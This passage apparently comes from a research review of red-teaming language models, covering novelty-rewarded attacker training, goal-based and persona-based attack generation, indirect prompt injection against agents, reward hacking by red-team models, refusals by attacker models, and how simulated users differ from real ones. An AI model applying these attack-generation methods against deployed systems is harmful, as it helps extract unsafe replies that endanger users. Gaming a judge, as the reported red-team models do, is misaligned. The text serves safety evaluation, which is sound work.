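Hong and colleagues borrowed a remedy from research on curiosity in reinforcement learning, where a program earns extra reward for reaching situations that it has not met before. Their red-team model earns extra for prompts unlike those it has already written. For each prompt x and reply y, the quantity to maximise is, on average,

R(y) − β × KL(p ‖ p₀) − λ₀ × log p(x) + λ₁ × B₁(x) + λ₂ × B₂(x).

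R and KL again stand for harm and drift. The term with log p(x) rewards text that the model was unlikely to write, which keeps its output random. B₁ is higher when a prompt shares fewer word sequences with all earlier prompts, and B₂ is higher when its meaning, represented by an embedding, is further from theirs. The reward for even a reliable attack therefore gradually falls as the model repeats it. The weights λ₀, λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts.

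In one experiment, the red-team model added a few words to the start of a film review to make the target model continue it offensively. Rewarding novelty made the prompts much more varied, with about the same success rate. Against two instruction-following models, it also raised the success rate, which suggests that ordinary training missed effective attacks because it stopped exploring too early.

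Simpler remedies did worse. A heavier penalty for drifting increased variety but reduced success. Drawing words more randomly helped, but much less than the novelty rewards. Rewarding randomness alone slightly increased the variety of meaning but did not reduce the overlap in wording. A model can choose quite randomly among a few familiar questions, whereas the novelty rewards use a record of everything it has written to make those questions less rewarding.

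Hong and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to avoid toxic replies. This model had produced no toxic replies to an existing set of prompts, but the new method found 196 prompts that drew replies classified as toxic. The count is somewhat suspect. In one published example, the model's reply says that a language model cannot become a doctor, and the classifier gives it a 94% probability of being toxic. Another reply, which denies that a child can do anything for a parent, scores 85%. These answers are silly and perhaps rude, but few people would call them toxic, so the search found errors in the classifier as well as any faults in the model.

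The novelty reward also weakens as training goes on. In *DiveR-CT*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to averaging each new prompt's similarity to all earlier ones. Suppose a model has written 10,000 prompts and then writes an unusual one whose average similarity to them is 0.2. If it writes the same prompt again, the average rises only to 0.20008, so the copy earns almost as much for novelty as the original. Zhao and colleagues instead compare each prompt only with its nearest neighbours among the earlier ones. An exact copy then has a neighbour with a similarity of 1, so its reward drops at once.

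They also question whether a red-team model should maximise harm. A reply that a classifier scores at 0.96 is not reliably worse than one it scores at 0.83, so they treat harm as a threshold to reach. The weight on harm rises while the average score is below the threshold and falls when it is above, so that variety counts for more. Fixed weights need tuning for each model or task, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. When Zhao and colleagues used fixed weights against better-defended Llama models, the success rate dropped sharply.

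*CoFiBreak* (2026) rewards an attack for variety only if it reaches a threshold, so a model cannot earn rewards with attacks that are unusual but harmless. It also removes information about the harmful request from each embedding before comparing attacks, so that a familiar approach doesn't count as new just because the subject has changed. Against several advanced models, the method found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many distinct successful strategies as the best competing method.

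*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains a red-team model to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, instead of training it to maximise reward. In the example with four questions, the one that works 50% of the time would make up 27% of the output and the others about 24% each, so the model would keep writing all four. Zhao and colleagues object that earlier methods of this kind needed a starting collection of human-written attacks and gave the model no incentive to look for new types. Matching probabilities to rewards preserves the variety that a search has found, but doesn't ensure that the search finds new types of attack.

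### Goals first, attacks second

Novelty rewards encourage a model to write attacks that differ from its earlier ones, but they don't specify what it should try instead. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues therefore first compiled a long and varied list of goals, then trained a red-team model to write an attack for whichever goal it received.

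Goals are easy to collect because they do not have to work as attacks. The OpenAI researchers could show a language model a few goals and ask for 200 more, or they could start from requests that people had already written. For their main test of unsafe replies, they took human-written requests from an Anthropic dataset. A language model turned each request into a goal and a matching criterion, such as whether the reply explains how to commit a particular crime. They used 5,000 of these pairs for training and 654 for testing. Most of the variety in subject therefore came from people, and training was meant to make the attacks effective.

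The reward multiplies four scores:

R = success × similarity to an example for the goal × difference from earlier attacks × brevity.

Because the scores are multiplied, a high score on one count cannot offset a very low score on another. The success score averages two judgements, one on whether the reply meets the goal's criterion and one from a general classifier of unsafe text. The researchers also scored brevity because the model could otherwise make its attacks look different by padding them with arbitrary text.

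Even when the goals varied, the attacks often followed one pattern with the subject swapped, much like the crowd workers' templates. Beutel and colleagues therefore had the model write five attacks in a row for each goal and rewarded it for making each one different from those before it. In the full version of the method, the comparison ignores the part of the embedding that represents the goal, so it mainly measures differences in style.

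They tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo and measured diversity as the average distance between the attacks' embeddings, so identical attacks score 0. A model trained only for success succeeded 96% of the time, with a diversity of 0.02. A model given only a goal and an example, without further training, had a diversity of 0.24 but succeeded only 1% of the time. The full method succeeded 79% of the time with a diversity of 0.14, and it scored 0.48 for variety of style, compared with 0.05 for training on success alone. Hong and colleagues' novelty rewards gave a diversity of 0.08 and a success rate that averaged 69% but varied greatly across three training runs. The attacks from the novelty rewards still looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

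These success rates count any reply that the general classifier flagged. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the replies met the goals, the rate was only 15% for the version that writes one attack at a time and 3% for the versions that write several. Satisfying both the classifier and the goal check was hard, and training mostly improved the classifier's score. Counting all 654 goals as subjects tested would greatly overestimate the coverage.

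The goals worked better in another experiment, where they were the only measure of success. The researchers tested indirect prompt injection, the kind of hidden command that contestants used against AI agents. No general classifier can recognise a successful injection, because the same reply may be right for one user's request and wrong for another's, so the researchers judged each attack by its goal's own criterion. Training raised the success rate from 2% to between 32% and 42%, depending on the version, and the attacks remained nearly as varied as before.

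### General-purpose red-team models

A red-team model trained with one classifier may target only the kinds of harm that the classifier recognises, or even a single kind, such as profanity. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) wanted a model that could take any goal described in plain language, including goals absent from its training. They built 36,220 training briefs, each from a general goal, a specific example of it and a suggested way of disguising the request. A large language model wrote the examples, the disguises and five yes-or-no questions per goal for judging the replies.

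The red-team model was Qwen3-8B, which is fairly small. It received a reward of 1 for a successful attack, 0 for an unsuccessful one and −0.2 for text in the wrong format. On the fifteen goals used in training, most of which were kinds of offensive or sexual language, the success rate rose from 33.89% to 85%. On six unseen goals, all related to computer code, it rose from 20.87% to 29.35%.

Some of what the model learned carried over to new goals, but far less than the 85% suggests. The method of assessment also differed, with a language model assessing the familiar goals and fixed programs that look for specific features in a reply assessing the unseen ones. Another version of the red-team model reached 37.8% on the unseen goals, even though it had done less well in the tests the researchers used to choose the best version. Selecting a model for its performance on familiar goals can therefore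 mean passing over one that generalises better.

On average, successful attacks by the trained models were slightly more alike than those by the original Qwen model. Among the trained models, however, the more successful ones also tended to write more varied attacks. Higher success therefore does not always mean less variety, at least when thousands of different briefs lead the model to write different attacks.

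Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for attacks that differed from a reference set generated by the untrained model. In one configuration, this slightly reduced success on the familiar goals but raised it on the unseen ones, and the successful attacks became more varied than even the original model's. When the researchers added the same reward to their best configuration, training collapsed and the success rate on familiar goals fell extremely low. They had weighted success and variety equally and lacked the computing power to try other weightings, so better tuning might prevent the collapse. Until someone shows that it does, every training run that uses a diversity reward needs checking.

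### Composing briefs adaptively

Varying the brief can also produce variety without changing the red-team model. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) starts from a public collection of about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,300 tactics for disguising them, all gathered from the internet. Combining one request with two tactics gives more than eight trillion possible briefs. An earlier method, WildTeaming, combines requests and tactics at random, which produces variety but wastes many attempts on combinations that are unlikely to work.

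The researchers, at the bank Capital One, added a small neural network that chooses among the combinations. In each round, it predicts how well each of 500 random combinations will work and how uncertain that prediction is. It then draws a score for each combination from a normal distribution, with the prediction as the mean and the uncertainty as the spread, and selects the combination with the highest score. Combinations with uncertain predictions sometimes draw high scores, so the network keeps trying unfamiliar material instead of only material that has worked. The red-team model writes an attack from the selected combination, the target replies, a judge scores the reply, and the network updates its predictions. It never selects a successful combination again.

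A single setting controls how much uncertainty affects the choice. Zymet and colleagues compared a cautious version, which explores more, with an aggressive version, which concentrates on what has worked. Each made 10,000 attempts against Llama 3 70B:

| Method | Successful attacks | Different requests among them | Average similarity of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random mixing | 876 | 864 | 0.262 |
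| Cautious selection | 1,552 | 1,321 | 0.265 |
| Aggressive selection | 4,500 | 1,052 | 0.352 |

Cautious selection succeeded 77% more often than random mixing, with almost no increase in similarity. Aggressive selection produced 4,500 successes, nearly three times the 1,552 from cautious selection, but covered fewer different requests. A developer who wants to know how many kinds of request get through would therefore learn more from cautious selection.

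Putting more tactics in each brief helped to make the attacks more varied. Against a newer model, Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers gave the aggressive version three tactics per brief instead of one. Successes fell from 5,579 to 3,711, but the number of different requests among them rose from 1,900 to 2,725.

This method recombines existing texts, so developers can see which documented requests and tactics they have tried, but the method cannot select a request that is not in the collection. The network makes better use of variety that still comes largely from people on the internet.

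### Loopholes in the reward

A model trained with reinforcement learning can raise its score by exploiting flaws in the judge, which researchers call reward hacking. In another experiment, Casper and colleagues trained a red-team model to make GPT-3 produce false statements. The judge was first a classifier trained on an existing set of true and false claims, and the red-team model learned to write toxic nonsense that this classifier confidently labelled false. The researchers then had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's statements as true, false or neither, and trained a new classifier on the labels. With this classifier as the judge, the red-team model wrote prompts about American politics, a subject that attracts real misinformation.

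Padmakumar and colleagues ran into a similar problem in early trials with a single goal. To detect malicious software, their automated judge checked only whether the reply contained code, because no simple program can decide whether code is malicious. The red-team model learned to succeed with a vague request for a security script. When they later trained on many goals and gave the judge more detailed questions, they saw little of this problem.

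Developers can also reject unwanted attacks before scoring them. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains an attacking and a defending model against each other, discards attacks that do not resemble a plausible user's conversation. It also discards attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation, since the user would learn nothing new from the reply. These filters help keep the attacks close to the definition of a red-team instruction, but they make coverage depend on what the developers consider plausible.

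### Inherited biases

Even a red-team model that hasn't been trained to succeed favours some subjects, because some subjects and groups of people appear far more often than others in the text it learned from. Perez and colleagues consider this a main limitation of their approach, and they generated hundreds of thousands of questions partly to reach the less likely ones. If a subject comes up once in 100,000 questions, a set of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including it, while a set of 500,000 will contain about five examples. The researchers advise examining small groups of failures as carefully as large ones, because something rare in the generated set may be common among real users.

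Generating more instructions doesn't help with subjects that the model almost never raises, so Perez and colleagues also recommend writing prompts for specific subjects. This works only for subjects that somebody has noticed are missing. A larger model doesn't necessarily produce more varied text. With the one-line prompt, the small version of Gopher had a Self-BLEU of 0.33, compared with 0.42 for the large one, and a lower score means more variety.

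When the same model is both writer and target, Perez and colleagues expect a large overlap between the problems it has and those it can find. In one case, Gopher generated a question about a specific organisation or person whose email address the chatbot had memorised. An outside writer would have had less reason to write that question. But a subject that is rare in the model's training text will probably be missing from its questions too, so the test will not show how the target handles it.

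*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) describes an experiment designed to show that the ranking of target models by attack success rate can depend on which red-team model is used. Developers who test with only one red-team model cannot tell whether another would produce the same ranking.

*RedTopic* (2025) proposes a measure of topic diversity, which shows whether successful attacks cluster in a narrow area or spread across many subjects. The measure is especially useful when testers can make only a limited number of attempts, because each near-copy then takes the place of a question on another subject.

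### Refusals by the red-team model

Developers train most public models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write a red-team instruction can look like one. In preliminary tests for *ADVERSA* (2026), GPT-4, now an old model, refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Beutel and colleagues also warn that a red-team model with safety training may refuse the task. Refusal rates vary, however. Padmakumar and colleagues used a model with safety training, and a third of its attacks on the familiar goals succeeded even before they trained it further.

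Refusals affect the test set's coverage as well as the cost of generating it. A model will probably refuse to write a request for help with a serious crime more often than it refuses to write a rude question. If testers discard the refusals and keep sampling until they have enough instructions, the finished set will contain too few of the most serious requests. Counting the refusals for each subject would reveal this gap, which can't be seen from the size of the set.

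## Simulated users compared with real people

Crowd workers and red-team models both imitate malicious users, and an imitation can succeed at one level and fail at another. The wording is plausible if a reader would believe a person typed it. The imitated user is plausible if their motive, knowledge and reactions fit together. The set of test instructions is representative if it contains blunt questions, cover stories and abandoned attempts in the same proportions that real malicious users produce.

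The proportions of different kinds of simulated users matter when developers want to estimate a risk. Suppose 90% of malicious users ask plainly and succeed 2% of the time, while 10% invent a professional pretext and succeed 50% of the time. The ASR among real users is then 6.8%. A simulator that writes equal numbers of both kinds of instruction would give an ASR of 26%, even if every instruction were realistic. Developers who knew the true proportions could reweight the results, but reweighting cannot account for a kind of user that the simulator never plays. Proportions matter less for finding faults, because a fault is worth repairing even if few people would run into it.

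### Personas as a source of variety

Persona methods mainly try to imitate a plausible person. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Apple, added personas to RainbowPlus, which automatically rewrites existing harmful requests, called seeds, to fit different risk categories and styles of attack. They wrote four personas by hand. Two are experts in persuasion, a political strategist and a historian with a revisionist agenda, and two are ordinary users, a stay-at-home mother in Texas and a yoga instructor in Pittsburgh. The expert descriptions list professional skills and motives, while the ordinary ones give age, ethnicity, religion, politics, wealth and daily habits. The red-team model is given a persona and a seed, and rewrites the seed as that person might put it.

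The method can also generate personas as it runs, in a loop. A language model writes a new persona to suit the current seed, then scores the new and current personas from 0 to 1 on how well each would produce harmful variations of that seed. The method keeps the higher-scoring persona and chooses the new one in a tie, which helps to prevent one persona from taking over. The loop therefore selects people who would be good at attacking with a given request, however rare they are. Generating even ordinary users takes some effort, because language models tend to invent professional red-teamers even when told otherwise. The prompt for ordinary users therefore specifies everyday people in capital letters.

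In the 2025 version, GPT-4o was the red-team model, the target and the judge. The 2026 version, *PersonaTeaming*, keeps those results and adds five more targets from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families, but GPT-4o still writes and judges. The averages over all six targets are:

| Condition | ASR | Variety (1 − Self-BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus alone | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| With political strategist | 21.0% | 0.553 |
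| With revisionist historian | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| With stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| With yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| With generated experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| With generated ordinary users | 16.0% | 0.670 |
| Generated experts, no RainbowPlus | 19.0% | 0.510 |
| Generated ordinary users, no RainbowPlus | 14.2% | 0.535 |

Expert personas made the attacks more successful, but the two fixed ordinary personas did not. Against GPT-4o alone, both ordinary personas had a success rate of 13%, compared with 11% for the baseline, but this lead disappeared when more models were tested. *PersonaTeaming* attributes the shortfall to the more robust targets. Its results for each model suggest otherwise, since the mother persona beat the baseline on two of the three large models and fell short on all three small ones.

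Generated personas gave more variety than most fixed ones, presumably because every attack written as a fixed persona, such as the strategist, draws on the same description. The fixed personas may be more repetitive than the table shows. For example, the table reports a variety of 0.55 for the strategist, but the paper's figures for each model average 0.50. Personas also worked poorly in place of a plan of topics. Without RainbowPlus's categories, the generated ordinary users' attacks on the larger Qwen model had a variety of only 0.10 and stayed close to the seeds.

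The researchers suggest that stated motives make the instructions more successful, while details of daily life make them more varied. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of motives, because the expert personas also list skills in manipulation. If GPT-4o, the judge, treats its own expert-style instructions as more menacing, it may flag more harmless replies to them, and part of the experts' advantage would come from judging errors. Labels from people or an unrelated model would show whether this happens.

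### Practitioners writing their own personas

The 2026 work also put the method into an interface and tried it with 11 people who test generative AI for a living. They rewrote seeds by hand for about ten minutes, used ready-made risk categories and attack styles for another ten, and then spent half an hour writing personas and editing the results.

All but one participant wrote a persona about themselves, usually with hobbies and some personal background. When they wrote about someone else, they focused on skills and expertise, such as a spy who speaks three languages. They were also more willing to push a fictional character towards harmful requests. One said that writing "I" felt too close and "I kept pulling back". Asking red-teamers to invent a character may therefore protect them from some distress, but it also makes their attacks draw less on their own experience.

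All the participants were surprised by what the model did with their personas. It used a product designer's self-description to write a complaint about time wasted on accessibility and a request for a speech belittling disabled people's needs, and the target model complied. But one participant noticed that most of the instructions sounded like an outsider describing a group, not like a member of it speaking. The South Korean tutor who had the chatbot play a snobbish parent drew on something he had heard in his own work, which a label such as "tutor, regional university" would not have included.

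Participants who edited the generated instructions more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), and those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). With only 11 participants, these correlations are weak evidence, and more edits also mean more attempts. Since everyone used the persona tool last and for longest, the study cannot separate the tool's benefit from the effect of practice.

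### Personas instead of seeds

A persona attached to a seed can change who is asking and how, but the subject still comes largely from the seed. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) asked a red-team model to write harmful requests without seeds, from the viewpoint of personas in a large public collection, which language models had derived from web text. They sent a first batch to six small target models and counted, for each instruction, how many models gave an unsafe reply. They then trained another model to predict this count from the instruction alone, kept new instructions with a predicted count of 5 or 6, and sent those with low predicted counts back for rewriting.

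Of the personas behind the most successful instructions, 49% had a neutral attitude, 47% a positive one, and only 2% a negative one. About half had advanced skills. Health care was the most common field, at 21%, followed by construction at 19%. A typical request looked like a professional's technical question with the harmful purpose left implicit.

Polite experts dominate *AutoRed*'s figures, but the figures cover only requests that passed a filter for success, so they give little evidence of how common such people are among real malicious users. If the starting collection consisted mostly of neutral professionals, they would dominate the results even without being better attackers. And if blunt requests from angry beginners usually fail, the filter removes them, however common they are in real use.

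### Playing the user turn by turn

The persona methods above mostly produce single messages, whereas a user simulator responds to each of the target's replies by either writing the next message or ending the conversation. Testers can then see what happens after a refusal, when a determined person changes tactics.

Small errors in a simulated user's behaviour add up over several turns. Suppose half of real users try again after each refusal, while a simulator does so 80% of the time. After three refusals, one in eight real users is still trying, compared with about half of the simulated ones. A ten-turn test would then mostly measure how a model responds to a degree of persistence that few people have. A simulator could just as easily be less persistent than real users and give up after the first refusal.

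Safety training may make the second error more likely. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that language models play characters less faithfully as the characters become less moral, and attributed this to training that suppresses traits such as deceit and selfishness. The characters came from fiction, so it is an inference that the same models would make unconvincing fraudsters or stalkers. Diao and colleagues chose a red-team model with weaker safety training because it was less likely to reject harmful requests, but a simulator that agrees to play a criminal may still play one too gently.

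### Cooperative customers

The most direct evidence on simulated users comes from customer service. In τ-bench, a public test of AI agents, one model works as the agent and another plays a customer with a task such as returning an order. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria play the customer, with GPT-4o as the agent throughout. Each person attempted four of 18 shopping tasks, which the researchers had sorted into six levels of difficulty by running each one five times with a simulated customer.

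They measured how far the simulation was off as a weighted average over the levels,

error = w₁ × |h₁ − s₁| + … + w₆ × |h₆ − s₆|,

where h is the success rate with people, s the rate with simulated customers, and w the share of human attempts at that level. For the American participants, the error was 15.1 percentage points, and it ran in both directions. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with a simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, the human rate was only 39%.

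Chance probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. A task that succeeds 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some tasks labelled 0% would have scored higher in a rerun with the same simulator. Chance is a weaker explanation for the gap in the middle of the scale, where luck could have pushed a task's label up or down.

The simulated customer also represented some groups of people much better than others. The error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants under 35, it was 13 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for Indian participants.

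Simulated customers used polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, about twice the human rate of 19.9%. They also asked questions nearly twice as often as people did. The researchers attributed 62.2% of failed conversations with people to the user, but only 40% of those with simulated customers. Real customers misunderstand, leave things out or follow only part of their instructions, and simulations tend to miss the resulting problems. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67% of the time with one model simulating the customer and 75.9% with another.

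*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 τ-bench tasks. The simulators behaved more uniformly and cooperatively than the people did, gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. Many also rated the agent more favourably, which matters if testers let the simulator decide whether an attack succeeded.

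### Caution and uniformity

Security and privacy are closer to the subject of red teaming, because people often act against their stated principles in these areas. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, built 30 tests from 15 published studies of people. The tests cover attitudes, behaviour and the links between them, such as whether people who worry more also disclose less. Twelve language models played groups of participants matched on age, sex, education and income. The models' average scores were between 50 and 64 out of 100.

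For the behaviour tests, a score of 50 means that the simulation showed no effect at all. If r is the ratio between how often simulated people do something in two conditions, and it exceeds 1 when the effect runs in the same direction as in the human study, the score is

50 + 50 × ln(r) / ln(100), for r between 1 and 100.

When the persona contained only demographic details, the behaviour tests averaged 56, not far above the score for no effect. The formula also leaves out the size of the human effect, so a simulation that greatly exaggerates a tendency scores better than one that gets it right.

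Simulated users were often too cautious and too alike. In one test, they chose whether to give false details on a website with or without a link to its privacy policy. People in the original study disclosed more when they saw the link. Personas with a general attitude to security gave false details in at least 99 of 100 cases, with or without the link. Personas written for the situation gave false details in 100 cases without the link and 21 with it, in line with the human result.

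Adding detail to a persona can make its behaviour more responsive but also remove the differences between people. The same situation-specific personas did badly on attitudes. Asked whether they shred or burn personal documents, 754 of 759 gave the highest answer. Only 461 did so when the persona described a general attitude to security, and many of the others mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder.

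Larger models were no more accurate. GPT-4.1 came last, behind its smaller versions, and extra reasoning didn't help GPT-5. Li and colleagues suggest that capable models may be too consistent to imitate people who decide in a hurry. They distinguish believable simulations, which are good enough for thinking up possible problems, from accurate ones, which could predict how many people would do something. They also warn against assuming that simulated users are accurate in adversarial testing, because theirs often overapplied security rules.

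### Reactions to disagreement and uncertainty

A simulator may show the right amount of a behaviour on average but show it at the wrong moments. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) tested this with WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, using cases in which the user had stated a position and the assistant had challenged or endorsed it. A language model read each conversation through the assistant's reply and wrote the user's next message. A second model then judged whether the real and simulated messages pushed back.

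Across 1,777 such cases, real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, pushed back after 27.1% of both. Huang measures the mismatch by subtracting the real difference from the simulated one:

D = (27.1 − 27.1) − (20.5 − 8.2) = −12.3 percentage points.

A simulator that is always somewhat too argumentative would score zero on this measure, because a constant excess cancels out. Luna, however, pushed back mainly when the assistant's position was wrong (49% of the time after wrong challenges and 21% after correct ones), while real users hardly distinguished between the two (24% and 19%). Luna sometimes even corrected the opinion it was supposed to hold.

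The size of the mismatch is less certain than its direction. After a challenge, Luna often claimed that the assistant had misread its request, and about half of those messages were indirect insistence. Counting them as pushback would shrink D to between −8 and −5 points. Language models did all the labelling, and D was near zero with one alternative judge.

Other simulators came closer to the human pattern but pushed back too often. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43.4% of challenges and 23.6% of endorsements, about twice the human rates or more. Showing a simulator examples of real users' replies can improve its wording, and with Luna it also brought the overall rate closer to that of real users, but it did not make Luna more sensitive to disagreement.

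Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, studied a different reaction, the decision to trust an answer. In an earlier study, 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer, with a phrase such as "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Wang and Hu put the same 90 questions to openly available models and compared how often the models and the people relied on the AI, across five subject areas and three degrees of certainty.

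Mistral Small, the model closest to real people, was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. The direction of error varied by model. When the AI sounded sure, people relied on it 83–90% of the time and Mistral Small 33–53%. When it sounded unsure, people relied on it at most 15% of the time, but Phi 3.5 mini did so at least 66% of the time. Giving Phi varied personas cut its average error from 37.8 to 20 points but raised its error on differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2. The comparison rests on one small human study and includes none of the leading commercial models.

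### What carries over to malicious users

None of the five comparisons focused on people trying to cause harm. They studied ordinary customers, survey respondents and chatbot users, so any claim about simulated attackers is an inference. The safest inference is that testers should run more than one simulator before trusting an attack success rate. Changing the simulator can move a shopping agent's success rate by nine points, and testers have no reason to expect attack success rates to be unaffected. Realistic wording is also weak evidence of realistic behaviour, for simulated attackers as much as for simulated ordinary users.

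Uniformity probably carries over too, because red-team models also tend towards it when they write single instructions. The direction of other errors is harder to predict. Simulated customers pushed back less than people did, while most of Huang's simulators pushed back more, so no single correction would suit both. Instructing a simulator to persist could also override its default behavior.

Simulated attackers may differ from real ones in two ways that should be tested directly. Simulated customers give more information at the start than real ones do, and a simulated attacker that did the same would reveal a harmful purpose in the first message. That would make the request easier to refuse than one that emerges over several turns. Simulated attackers may also show more knowledge than real ones. A real beginner might ask for help with a fraud based on a mistaken idea of how banks work, and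 a simulator that corrects the mistake would never test how the target model handles it.

Much the same doubt applies to crowd workers. They are real people, but they are paid to pretend, face no consequences and have no use for the answer. Someone who actually wants to find a former partner's address has reasons to keep trying or to stop that a worker with five conversations to finish does not have.

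### Logs of real misuse as a yardstick

Researchers can check instructions from crowd workers and simulated users against records of real conversations, which contain what people typed for their own purposes. Some test sets, including OpenAI's, already draw on such records. ToxicChat, a dataset described in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), takes its requests from users of a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna.

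Huang's design would suit this purpose well. Researchers could collect logged conversations in which a model refused a harmful request, have a simulator continue each one from the refusal, and compare how many real and simulated users leave, repeat the request, reword it or offer a justification. Some of the challenges in Huang's sample were refusals, though the study did not single out harmful requests. The same comparison would work for crowd workers, who could take over the conversation at the refusal.

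Harmful requests are probably a small part of any log, which limits how finely researchers can compare them. If one conversation in a thousand contained a harmful request, a million conversations would yield a thousand examples, or about 60 for each of Anthropic's 16 policy areas. Researchers need a classifier to find these requests, and if it detects only blunt ones, real users will seem blunter than they are.

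Chat logs don't record users' intent. The same question about poisons could come from a novelist, a worried parent, a poisoner or somebody testing the chatbot, and visitors to a public demonstration probably include many testers. Careful offenders may avoid any service that keeps records. WildChat's publishers also strip out personal information, which may include the details that a stalker asked about.

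Users also adapt to the model they are using. The WildChat conversations that Huang used date from April 2023 to July 2025, and people who learned what worked on those chatbots may approach a current one differently. To know their current mix of malicious requests, developers need recent logs from their own service, which outside researchers can rarely examine.

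## How the brief given to red-teamers sets the coverage

Logs contain only what users have already tried on existing models. To test for anything else, developers have to decide what to ask red-teamers for and put it in the brief. With an open brief, red-teamers choose the subject and try to get harmful replies of any kind from the model. A list-led brief tells them which harm to aim for, taken from a list the developers drew up beforehand. Among the human red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues sorted this way, 21 named specific categories of harm and five were open-ended.

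### What open and list-led briefs miss

With an open brief, researchers learn what their set of attacks covers only after they have paid for it. Ganguli and colleagues noticed only after collecting their attacks that nobody had asked for harmful code. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) explain in *STAR* that such gaps arise because people drift towards subjects they know and weaknesses that are easy to exploit, and that pay that rewards easy finds makes this worse. Collecting more attacks costs money and may only enlarge the same clusters of similar attacks.

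A brief based on a list can send people to code or any other topic, but only if someone has thought to list it. Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers often used the tag "Other", and a brief built on the named tags would have given workers no reason to attempt whatever that tag covered. *RedTopic* describes a similar trade-off for red-team models, where methods that start from a list of topics adapt poorly and methods without one lose topic variety as they optimise for success.

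A long list can also cover harms unevenly. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses 7,826 harmful requests in 10 categories and 55 subcategories, and each subcategory has between 28 and 599 requests. If testers report one success rate for the whole set, the largest subcategory counts about 21 times as much as the smallest. The sizes reflect how often each type of harm appears in existing records, so a new or poorly documented harm will tend to get few requests.

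Developers can make a list less restrictive by broadening its entries. In *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), each entry is a policy covering a category of unsafe behaviour, and the red-team model may aim at anything the policy forbids. The paper also proposes a coverage score based on the number of policy categories in which the attacks expose weaknesses. A high score can mean either a good red-team method or an unsafe target. A target that never failed would score zero however broad the test, so the score cannot replace a count of what the testers tried.

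Some exercises set the goals but let participants choose their methods. For *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 48 master's students in Rome worked on nine tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden word. The researchers then labelled the conversations using a list of attack techniques from the literature, and refined the list based on what the students had done. This freedom helps researchers find techniques missing from the list, but harms that the tasks don't cover would still go untested.

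### STAR and its five parameters

*STAR*, short for SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming, is the most carefully documented attempt to steer human red-teamers. Software wrote a new brief for every conversation by filling in a template with up to five parameters. Each brief gave the worker a content policy rule to make the chatbot break, a level of aggression (low, medium or high) and a situation to imitate, such as looking for information or entertainment. The worker also had to commit to a topic before starting, either their own choice or a random suggestion. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the brief added a group of people to target. The 15 possible groups were four racial labels, three gender labels and the eight combinations of race with male or female.

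In January 2024, Weidinger and colleagues had 225 red-teamers hold 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot, about 37 each. The conversations averaged 16.4 turns, compared with the usual one to four in Ganguli and colleagues' set. The red-teamers were paid by the hour, at or above the local living wage, so they gained nothing by rushing. Red teaming and annotation together took 3,236 hours, or about 23 minutes of paid work per conversation.

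Two annotators then judged whether the chatbot had broken the assigned rule, on a four-point scale from "definitely" to "definitely not", and explained their answers in writing. For attacks on a particular group, the researchers normally chose annotators who belonged to it. Medical professionals judged conversations about health, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. If the two ratings were at least two steps apart, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations and gave a third rating. The researchers kept all three ratings.

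To see whether matching annotators to the targeted group made a difference, the researchers also had people outside the group annotate some of the attacks. Group members found a broken rule in 50% of hate-speech conversations and outsiders in 41%. For stereotypes the rates were 44% and 41%, a gap that chance could explain. The paper's text gives combined rates of 45% for group members and 30% for outsiders, but its table gives 39% for outsiders, so the true gap is probably about six points rather than fifteen.

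Annotators from the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders more often objected when the chatbot let a user's offensive remark pass without comment, and they gave it more credit for disclaimers. Matching attackers to the targeted group had no clear effect. The chatbot broke the assigned rule 26% of the time when people attacked their own group and 29% when outsiders did.

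Arbitrators usually weighed both annotators' explanations instead of simply backing one. Even so, overall agreement was only moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Annotators repeatedly disagreed about whether a fictional story that contains stereotypes promotes them. Even when the brief names the rule that a worker should try to make the model break, people can still disagree about whether the model broke it.

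### The coverage that STAR achieved

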